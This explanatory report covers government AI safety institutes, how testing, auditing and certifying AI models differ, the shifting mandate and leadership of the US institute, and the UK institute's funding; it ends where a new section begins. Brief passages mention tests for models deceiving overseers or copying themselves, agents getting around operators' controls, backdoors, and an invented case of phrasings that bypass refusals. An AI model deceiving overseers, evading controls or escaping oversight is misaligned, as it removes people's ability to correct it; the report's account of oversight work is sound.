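# Government AI safety institutes and voluntary audits of AI models

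## What is a government AI safety institute, and how does testing a model differ from auditing or certifying it?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an institute or a similar body, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Some of these bodies had other names from the start, and the British and American institutes have since changed their names.

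The institutes focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software. The company that trains such a model and decides on its release is its developer. There is some dispute about where the frontier begins. The UK government acknowledged this in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) and described the frontier as "the cutting edge of technological advancement in AI". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. On that definition, an unchanged model can drop out of the frontier because better ones arrive. Legislators tend to want a threshold they can write into a statute, and they base it on the amount of computation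 used in training, the developer's revenue or the model's capability.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 the people who knew most about what the new AI models could do worked for the companies that sold them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, made this central to his case for an institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He told the Royal Society on 26 October that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, that they were competing to build the best models quickest, and that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework". His government's founding paper for the institute, published the following week, put it a little more carefully, saying that a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the big companies, and that no outsider could verify the results.

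Sunak and his ministers also argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, because the work requires secret knowledge. To find out whether a model gives real help to someone building a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and states guard that knowledge closely. This is probably the best reason for putting testers inside the state rather than paying a university to do the job, though it applies to only part of what the institutes went on to test.

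Sunak also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The institute therefore served as preparation for regulation and, for the time being, as a substitute for it.

The British body grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. It became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, as an international summit on AI safety closed at Bletchley Park. The countries at the summit said they were especially concerned about frontier AI, including deliberate misuse, systems that escape their makers' control, and particularly risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The U.S. Department of Commerce had announced an American counterpart a day earlier, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It would be part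 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. Araujo and colleagues put the American institute's funding at $10 million for 2024/2025 and its staff at around a dozen.

### Four jobs, and no power to compel

Testing models is the job that gives these bodies their character. An evaluation, in this setting, is a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. The UK government planned evaluations in four areas:

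- capabilities that would help a criminal or a weapon-maker
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving a human overseer or copying itself

The second job is to research how to test models. Without this research, an institute would have little idea how far to trust its tests. Evaluators can underestimate a model's capabilities, and the founding paper warned that evaluations might never find the full limits of those capabilities or show that the model's safeguards work.

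The third job is writing guidance and standards. This was prominent from the start in the plan for the American institute, which sits inside a standards agency. The Commerce Department wanted standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content. The fourth job is dealing with foreign counterparts. In 2023 the department promised to cooperate with the British institute and others in allied countries, but this job can also involve rivalry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the US institute under its present name, lists guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad as one of the institute's tasks.

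A regulator can demand documents, order changes and punish a company that refuses. Araujo and colleagues list the absence of such powers among the defining traits of the British, American and Japanese institutes. The UK government said its institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions about release. Even the institute's access to models depended on a pledge by the companies. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, evaluates general-purpose models much as an institute does but also enforces the EU's AI Act, so a developer that refuses to cooperate could face legal consequences.

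### From a standard to a certificate

Testing, auditing and certifying are separate activities, though the words sound nearly interchangeable in a press release. People who check boilers, toys and radio transmitters have long used fixed terms for them. The main terms apply to AI as follows.

| Term | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A tester measures what a model can do or how it behaves | Measurements, with no pass or fail of their own |
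| Audit | An independent examiner compares a developer's claims, systems or practices with stated criteria | A reasoned opinion |
| Certification | An independent body decides that a product or organisation meets a standard | A certificate with a scope and an expiry date |
| Accreditation | An authoritative body examines an auditor or certifier | Formal recognition that the examiner is competent and independent enough for the work |
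| Licensing | A public authority permits an activity that the law otherwise forbids | A permission, which the authority can refuse or revoke |

Licensing is the only one of the five that requires a law. In a mature industry, the other four form a chain, which *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) describes for NIST.

The chain begins with a standard, a written set of criteria, and every later step is limited by what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard for the cord alone will not make the pot electrically safe, because the heating element may still be dangerous. They also prefer standards that specify a result over standards that specify a design. Requiring a water pipe to withstand a given pressure, rather than to be copper of a given gauge, lets the manufacturer choose the material. This preference seems right for a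 technology that changes as fast as AI, but it depends on somebody knowing how to measure the result.

Next, an accreditor approves the people who will do the checking. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines accreditation as a formal demonstration of a body's competence, impartiality and consistent operation. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with a further standard, and in some systems peers from other accreditation bodies also assess them. Trust in accreditors therefore depends partly on their reputation.

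The auditor then gathers evidence and compares it with the criteria, which ISO/IEC require to exist before the audit begins. Test results can be part of the evidence, along with records, interviews and an inspection of the premises. Brundage and colleagues divide AI auditing into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true (such as how much computation went into training), and evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. They want "audit" to mean only an examination by an outsider with deep access to non-public information, whereas under ISO/IEC a company can audit itself.

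A certifier reviews the evidence, decides whether it shows that the product or organisation meets the standard, and, if so, issues a statement of conformity. Often the same organisation audits and certifies. An audit can also end with an opinion rather than a certificate, as an audit of a company's accounts does, and Brundage and colleagues envisage reports that state how much assurance the auditor can offer. ISO/IEC caution that a statement of conformity is not by itself a legal guarantee, which buyers may overlook.

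Surveillance keeps a certificate valid by repeating some of the checks at intervals. Carnahan and Phelps describe the system for radio transmitters in the United States, where private certifiers must take samples from the supplier or the marketplace, check whether the devices still conform and report to the federal regulator every year. If a product no longer conforms, the certifier can suspend or withdraw its certificate. Surveillance is the hardest part of certification to apply to AI, because developers alter models and the software around them all the time, whereas a transmitter on a shelf stays the same. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit finding could become misleading within days or weeks.

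### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, typically as a buyer. A third-party examiner must be independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the product. A check by an outside consultant still counts as first-party if the consultant acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. Certification, by definition, requires a third party.

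Government institutes fit this scheme awkwardly. ISO/IEC class regulators and central government purchasers as second parties because they represent users. An institute that tests models for a government that also buys them arguably belongs there too, while one that only informs the public looks more like a third party. The label probably matters less than how the institute depends on developers. No developer controls an institute's conclusions, but a developer can refuse to hand over its model unless a law requires it to.

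Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the British and American institutes found safety problems before release and the developers then dealt with them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims about AI still rest "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they selected. The criticism is stronger when applied to private audits, since an auditor can be formally independent and still hope that the client will hire it again.

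### What "voluntary" means

A scheme is voluntary if no law punishes a company for staying out, but its rules may still be strict for those who join. The American ENERGY STAR programme for efficient appliances, for example, is voluntary but relies on independent certification to protect its label.

Staying out of a voluntary audit scheme can also become expensive. A government department may refuse to buy an unaudited model, and an insurer may refuse to cover one. Some insurers already exclude harms from AI. After an accident, a court may ask whether the company took reasonable care, which will be harder to show if it skipped a check its competitors accepted. Legislators can encourage audits with a safe harbour, a legal protection such as a presumption of reasonable care for those who follow a scheme. Brundage and colleagues expect buyers, insurers and uncertainty about legal liability to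 draw developers into auditing. Their argument rests on incentives, and some of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so it is not yet evidence that developers will join. They also concede that audits cost money, so careless developers gain an advantage if only careful ones pay for them.

### One model through the chain

Suppose a developer, Larkfield, has trained a frontier model, Heron (the names and figures here are invented). Larkfield's engineers run their own tests and publish the results, which is a first-party check. Six weeks before release, Larkfield also lets staff at an AI safety institute use Heron (pre-deployment access), with some safeguards switched off. The staff give Heron forty hacking tasks, and it completes fourteen. With the safeguards back on, they find two ways of phrasing a request that get past its refusals. They send Larkfield a report.

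The report contains measurements but no verdict, because nobody had set how many tasks out of forty would be too many. It also doesn't cover whether Larkfield's contractors could copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run Heron elsewhere, because nobody had asked the testers to check. Larkfield fixes one of the two weaknesses and releases Heron on schedule, as it is entitled to do. The company can then truthfully advertise the model as "tested by the government", but a customer would be wrong to take that to mean "approved by the government".

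Four months later, a hospital group says it will buy Heron only with a certificate. By now a standards body has published criteria that require a developer to let only named staff access the weights, log their access, and fix any known way around the safeguards within thirty days. Larkfield hires an accredited auditor, who reads the logs, interviews the staff and uses the institute's report as evidence. In the auditor's opinion, Larkfield meets the criteria on staff access and logs but fails the one on safeguards, because the second weakness has been open for more than five months. The institute's testers had reported the same weakness but had not passed or failed it, because they had no criterion to judge it against.

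Larkfield closes the gap and the auditor confirms the fix. A certifier reviews the file and issues a twelve-month certificate for the current version of Heron, run by Larkfield from two named data centres. In the fifth month, Larkfield enables Heron to run programs on its customers' computers. Nobody has checked that configuration, so the certifier suspends the certificate until somebody does. The hospital group stops using the model because its contract depends on the certificate. Larkfield's other customers keep using it. The law never required Heron to have a certificate to be sold, and a government could take it off the market only with a licensing law or some other power to forbid its sale.

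## How has the mandate of the US institute changed with the administration?

Congress has never passed a law creating the US institute or listing its duties. The Commerce Department set it up by announcement in 2023. It has since been renamed twice, and its instructions have come from presidential orders, a White House plan and, in 2026, officials who privately told its staff what to do. The published task lists are therefore only part of the evidence about its mandate, though they are the easiest to compare.

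### The first institute

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the department announced the institute. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it. Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of Biden's order gave NIST assignments on safety and security guidelines, AI-generated content and American leadership abroad, according to *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* by the think tank IAPS. NIST had asked for advice on how to examine AI systems, including by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. IAPS told NIST that outside examiners needed enough access, independence, expertise and resources.

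In its announcement, the department asked the institute for standards and for cooperation with allied countries. It did not list competition with China or foreign regulation among the aims.

The oldest entries in NIST's list of the institute's news, from 2024, fit those aims closely. They include draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks, two pre-release tests of models that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart, and the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, which the Commerce and State Departments hosted in San Francisco.

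The staff also wrote guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. The second draft, which NIST published as AI 800-1, has one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. A few months later, a new administration continued this work, telling the institute to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

### Repeal, and a new name in June 2025

Donald Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025 and signed his own. The institute survived the repeal because the Commerce Department had set it up by a separate announcement inside an existing agency. It was out of favour, though. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that staff had been bracing for changes since Trump took office, and that the institute had played no part in an AI summit in Paris earlier that year. Axios had also heard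 about an early draft of a press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely the same, including its international work, and kept the word "safety" in its planned name.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". His criticism is hard to match to anything the first institute had done, since its guidelines were voluntary, the misuse guidelines were still a draft, and it had no power to limit anybody.

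The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses more sober language in the list of tasks below the quotation. The institute would stay inside NIST and continue to write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models and coordinate with other agencies. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded at the time that the institute's primary role seemed "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said that the core mission was continuing under a new name and took this as a sign of bipartisan support.

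Both judgments are fair about the testing, but they pass over several changes in the text that turned out to matter.

The Commerce Department told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but did not define "demonstrable". The word most naturally means that a tester can show the risk in an experiment, for instance by watching a model complete a hacking task. Under that reading, the mandate leaves out most effects on society, such as bias. It probably also makes the loss of human control a low priority, because in 2025 the case for that danger rested largely on forecasts and contrived laboratory set-ups. The words "such as" leave the list open, so a later director could add a risk without changing the mandate.

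The statement also limits the institute to leading "unclassified" evaluations. The institute therefore had no promise of leading classified ones, and in June 2026 the White House gave those to others. The limit had seemed routine in 2025, because NIST is a civilian agency that publishes most of its work.

Lutnick also gave the institute international tasks. It was to assess the capabilities of American and adversaries' AI systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and search adversaries' models for security vulnerabilities, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and "malign foreign influence". He told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to work for American dominance of international standards. The original institute had worked with other governments mainly to agree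 on testing methods.

Authentication of AI-generated content disappeared from the institute's list, but NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, a separate and older part of the agency, was working on tests for deepfakes, according to slides from March 2026 (NIST, 2026).

Under the new text, the same small staff had to test American companies' products and help those companies. Lutnick described both roles when he said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. This gives the institute a motive to go easy on American models and find fault with Chinese ones, so the methods behind its comparisons of the two deserve careful scrutiny. Its published work offers some reassurance that it is not only trying to discredit Chinese models. In July 2026 it rated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download)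 at the time of its release.

### The AI Action Plan

Seven weeks after the renaming, on 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. It contains over 90 recommended actions, more than 25 of which name NIST, by NIST's count. Many of these are typical work for a measurement agency, such as supporting the science of evaluating models, keeping national-security tests up to date, helping federal agencies run their own evaluations, and writing technical standards for high-security data centres.

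Two others are political. The plan calls for NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. It also calls for research on whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers, with the results published "as appropriate". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, later described this as an explicit direction to the institute. That is accurate for the research itself, but the words "as appropriate" leave officials free to withhold the findings.

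By March 2026 the institute was describing its work in terms that the staff of 2024 would hardly have used. NIST's slides give it five focus areas:

- spreading the use of AI through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition between the United States and China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

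The institute's aims had changed much more than its tests. That list does not include protecting the public from a dangerous American model, unless "secure deployment" covers it. But the same slides describe tests of frontier models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, under the heading of national security, and give the goal as evaluating "frontier U.S. and foreign models".

The institute also gained a role in government purchasing. It signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement.

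### From AI to "super intelligence"

In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. More than 290 outside organisations, by the agency's count, work with the institute through the consortium. The National (2026) quoted NIST's reason, which was that the group had "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, and that the change would help to carry out the Action Plan. The new name lasted a few months, and by October ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, was referring to the NIST SI Consortium.

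On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in its communications, websites, reports and policy documents. Within about two weeks, the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the technologies in the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies need not revise older regulations, contracts or other historical documents. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to put into law.

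The institute tests models that companies sell now, but readers could easily assume from its present name that it studies hypothetical machines. Researchers normally reserve the word "superintelligence" for a machine that surpasses people at every mental task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of confusion for that reason.

The task list that NIST published under the institute's new name contains the same six tasks, in the same order, as Lutnick's list of June 2025. The only differences in wording are that "SI" replaces "AI" and that "NIST staff" replaces the Information Technology Laboratory as the group the institute works with. The following table compares the institute's official aims in the three periods.

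| Task | First institute, from November 2023 | CAISI, from June 2025 | CAISSI, since autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines and support voluntary standards | Yes, for safety, security and testing | Kept, with the stress on security | Kept |
| Test models under voluntary agreements with developers | Yes | Kept, for unclassified tests and with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Coordinate testing with other federal agencies | Yes | Kept | Kept, but since June 2026 other agencies run classified cyber tests |
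| Set standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Dropped from the institute's list; another part of NIST works on deepfakes | Still absent |
| Cooperate with foreign counterparts | Yes | Dropped from the list, though joint tests with the UK institute continued | Still absent |
| Resist foreign regulation of American technology | No | Added | Kept |
| Compare American and adversaries' systems and track competition | No | Added | Kept |
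| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | No | Added | Kept |
| Check Chinese models for party talking points and censorship | No | Added by the Action Plan in July 2025 | Not named; "malign foreign influence" could cover it |

Almost every change in the table happened in the summer of 2025. In 2026 the official text barely changed, but the institute's leadership, its right to publish and its chain of command all came into question.

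### Directors and money

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the institute, but he was gone within days. Accounts of what happened differ. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department selected somebody else. Khanna (2026) puts his tenure at four days. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the White House had asked Burns to leave, and that some officials attributed this to the dispute with Anthropic. On balance the evidence favours a decision by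 the White House, though all of it comes from unnamed sources.

The job went to Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had also worked at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). But Khanna wrote to Lutnick that, according to public reports, the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, and he asked for the justification. The administration did not disclose why Fall left, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

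Arvind Raman became acting head of the institute three weeks after he was sworn in as director of NIST on 30 June. The department said in July that it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks. Almost sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the institute still did not have one.

The institute's budget has stayed low and has changed less than its leadership. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK institute receives. Araujo and colleagues gave the same figure for 2024/2025, under Biden. Neither administration paid for a large testing body, and Lutnick and the Action Plan added tasks without a visible increase in funding. The $10 million has to cover assessments of new Chinese models, work on American ones, guidelines, standards and advice to other agencies.

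In June 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, praised the technical ability of the institute's staff to reporters. OpenAI already had a working relationship with the institute, which tests its models but cannot block a release. The other candidates for testing models were security agencies, and analysts thought that companies might fear delays if those agencies judged a model risky.

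### Who gives the instructions

Formally, the institute answers to the director of NIST, and through him to the Commerce Secretary. White House officials joined this chain of command in the spring of 2026. A senior Commerce Department official told the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited two of them to co-manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the report in October, dates the invitation to about six months earlier. If that is right, the invitation came around the time Burns lost his job.

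The first public sign came on 2 June, when Trump signed an executive order that assigned a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but not to the institute. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order, though internal testing continued. Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article's unnamed sources also said that the White House had made the institute take down an announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

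In March, NIST presented slides that described the institute as the "central hub" for testing models across the government and showed it chairing a taskforce that included the NSA and CISA. By June, in a reversal, the president had signed a mandate giving those two agencies their own testing role.

People inside the administration disagreed about the move. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Some colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order assigned a new group work that the institute was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House, worried that overzealous testing would slow the companies down, no matter who ran it. None of these positions was based on the six tasks listed on the institute's web page, which left open who should have the final say.

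In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of cyber vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not the institute. Since the institute is part of the department, the omission may mean less than it seems to.

In October, The Information reported that three senior officials of the institute would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made.

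The AP account of 8 November describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, who knew of the conversations and asked not to be named, told AP that institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which AP does not identify. The two reports may describe one arrangement at different stages, or a formal transfer that became an informal understanding. Their sources differ (serving officials for The Information, former ones for AP), and they agree on the direction in which authority was moving, but neither establishes who can now overrule whom.

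Critics cited by the AP fear that the White House could politicise decisions on issues from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that the institute's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others told the AP that being close to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

The optimists have a point, because the institute had been losing influence at a distance from the centre of government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that recent safety reports by OpenAI and Anthropic credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US institute with none. It also argues that the UK institute has more influence within its own government, and notes that the institute's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A testing body can therefore be close to a head of government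 and still do respected work. The American case is different, however, because an adviser brings findings to the prime minister, whereas a reporting line also allows officials to give the institute orders. Nothing had happened on funding by early November.

AP's account of the critics gives no example of a finding that anyone altered. Its description of the institute as an "independent division" of the Commerce Department also needs qualifying. The institute is part of NIST, and the Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so it has never been as independent as a central bank. It did have some distance from political leaders, and NIST had a habit of publishing measurements whether or not they pleased anybody. That habit is valuable, but an official can suspend it with a phone call, and if the Journal's sources are right, something close to that happened in June.

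In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the American lead in AI. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, is also a member. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told AP that these appointments treat the safety of models as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the institute, so how the institute relates to the force is unclear. If the force takes the lead on testing, the institute's restriction to unclassified work will matter more than it did in 2025.

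### Has the institute stopped publishing?

AP also states, incorrectly, that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July 2026, less than six weeks after the Journal reported the halt. Later in July, the institute and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In October, the institute, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance for developers on incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. None of the six tasks mentions that danger, so in this case the staff used the freedom that the words "such as" gave them to go beyond the list.

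NIST's web pages are of limited use for this check. Its general list of AI news includes the October guidance, the joint test with the British and a spring assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it gives no dates and omits the GLM-5.2 assessment. The list is therefore enough to disprove a claim that nothing was published, but not to prove that a type of report has been discontinued.

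AP's sentence has some basis, since the halt in June seems to have been real. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter of 26 June in which Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd especially valued the reports on DeepSeek because they warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese products. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared three weeks later. Either officials had lifted the halt by then or they had never meant it to cover Chinese models, and the public record does not show which.

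Khanna's letter of 13 August makes a narrower complaint that is better supported. He wrote that the institute had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and he asked whether it would test for them in future. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment is consistent with this, since it covers capabilities, safeguards and security but does not mention censorship. But the March 2026 slides still list a report called "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives" among the institute's products. Khanna clearly did not think that all publication had ended, because he quotes the Kimi K3 assessment. If AP meant this letter when it wrote that Congress had begun to ask questions in August, it made his complaint broader than it was.

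In 2024, the first institute and its British counterpart published tests of American developers' models, conducted before the models' release. Under the institute's later names, NIST has mostly published assessments of Chinese models after their release. These covered DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Moonshot's in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026. The institute still tests American models, but NIST's lists show no report devoted to one since the name change. This shift follows from the tasks that Lutnick added, and it began about eight months before the White House told the staff to stop publishing. The public can therefore learn little from the institute about how safe current American models are.

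### Continuity or redirection

One reading of this history is that the institute's name changed while its work continued, and considerable evidence supports this reading. The institute has stayed in NIST with about the same funding. NIST's slides from March 2026 list a January 2025 study of attacks on AI agents as CAISI's work, although the institute did not yet have that name. Its programme has covered chemical, biological and cyber risks under both presidents. It has support from both parties in Congress and from the largest developers, which is rare for an agency of its size. Trump did not close the institute in January 2025, though a new president who wanted to end government testing of AI could easily have done so.

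On the other reading, a body without statutory protection will do whatever the people in power want at the time. The events of 2026 support this reading. Officials removed a director within days, apparently because of his former employer. They also halted the publication of assessments, had an announcement taken down and then began moving the senior staff, all without needing to change the wording of the six tasks.

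The two readings are compatible if testing is distinguished from control over it. The institute has kept its ability to test models through every change of name so far, probably because each administration has found a use for it. Control over which models the staff report on, what they may publish and whom they answer to has changed with the politics. Outsiders depend mainly on that control, since unpublished test results are useful only to the government and the developer. FedScoop and MacKenzie correctly saw continuity in 2025, but it was in testing, the part of the mandate that is easiest for a government to keep.

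Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make the institute a permanent unit of NIST by law. A statute could prevent an administration from abolishing it by announcement, and Congress could include a duty to publish or a fixed term for the director. The White House could still influence the institute's work, as it did when it told NIST what words to remove from its risk framework, even though NIST has had a statutory basis for more than a century.

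## How do the British institute and its counterparts elsewhere differ?

Since 2023 the British institute has changed its name, its ministers and its place in government. Like the American institute, it has no statute to protect it, but it has several times as much money. In November 2026 its directors published a letter warning that AI could advance faster than the means of controlling it. Most of the other national bodies are smaller and younger. Few generalisations about them apply to the European Union's AI Office, because it can punish a developer that refuses to cooperate.

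### From taskforce to security institute

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of the British taskforce in June 2023, and it was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. It sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry Sunak had created a few months earlier, but Hogarth also reported directly to the prime minister. He stayed on as chair when the taskforce became the institute and still held the post in summer 2026.

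The British institute hired people from the companies whose models it was going to test. According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page in mid-2026, its research leaders had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. In Washington, by contrast, Collin Burns apparently lost the directorship of the US institute because he had worked for Anthropic. The British approach brought in people who know how developers build and test models, but some of the testers have former colleagues at the companies they examine and may later work there themselves.

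Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, which it runs with the Home Office and which covers fraud and images of child sexual abuse. It also gained closer links to the defence and cybersecurity agencies.

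The new name suggests a larger change than the research programme shows. In mid-2026 the institute gave seven examples of its research areas. Two of them, cyber misuse and the strength of safeguards, are security in the ordinary sense. Three concern the loss of human control:

- alignment, or how reliably a system behaves as its makers intend
- control, or how to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned
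- autonomy, which includes a system's ability to copy itself or do its own AI research

The remaining two are the use of AI to influence people's views and the resilience of society as AI spreads. Manipulation, one of the social effects in the 2023 founding paper, is therefore still included, but bias is not. The US institute's mandate stresses "demonstrable risks", which leaves much less room for loss of control. Both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name within four months of each other, but the British one kept loss of control as a subject, which is what most people in the field mean by "safety".

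### Money and people

DSIT gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). The department said this was enough to maintain current operations but warned that the figures were only a guide. A flat £60 million buys a little less each year as prices rise. Mint's *AI oversight* calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing frontier models and says it received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million is the sum of the four planned years at £60 million each, so it is not extra money on top of the annual budgets.

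In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the annual budget would rise to £100 million. AP put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. That ratio fits the earlier plan, but would be too high if the British budget rose to £100 million.

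The same package includes a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute tests models from both companies. It does not receive the credits, but they give the government another reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

By its own count, the British institute had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, plus policy and operations staff. The US institute had around a dozen staff in total in 2024. The British institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Some of its influence comes from funding outside researchers, to whom it can award more than £15 million in grants.

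The British institute's senior management has been less stable than its funding. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was still interim director in mid-2026. By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser, gave up those full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government promised a new adviser "in due course".

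### A move to the centre of government

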